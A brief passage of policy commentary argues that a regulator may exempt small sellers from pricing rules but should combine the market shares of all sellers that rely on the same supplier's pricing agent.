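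A governor could exempt sellers with a small share of the market, since they have little influence on prices. But it should combine the market shares of all sellers that use the same supplier's product, because hundreds of small shops with the same pricing agent may affect buyers as much as one large chain.
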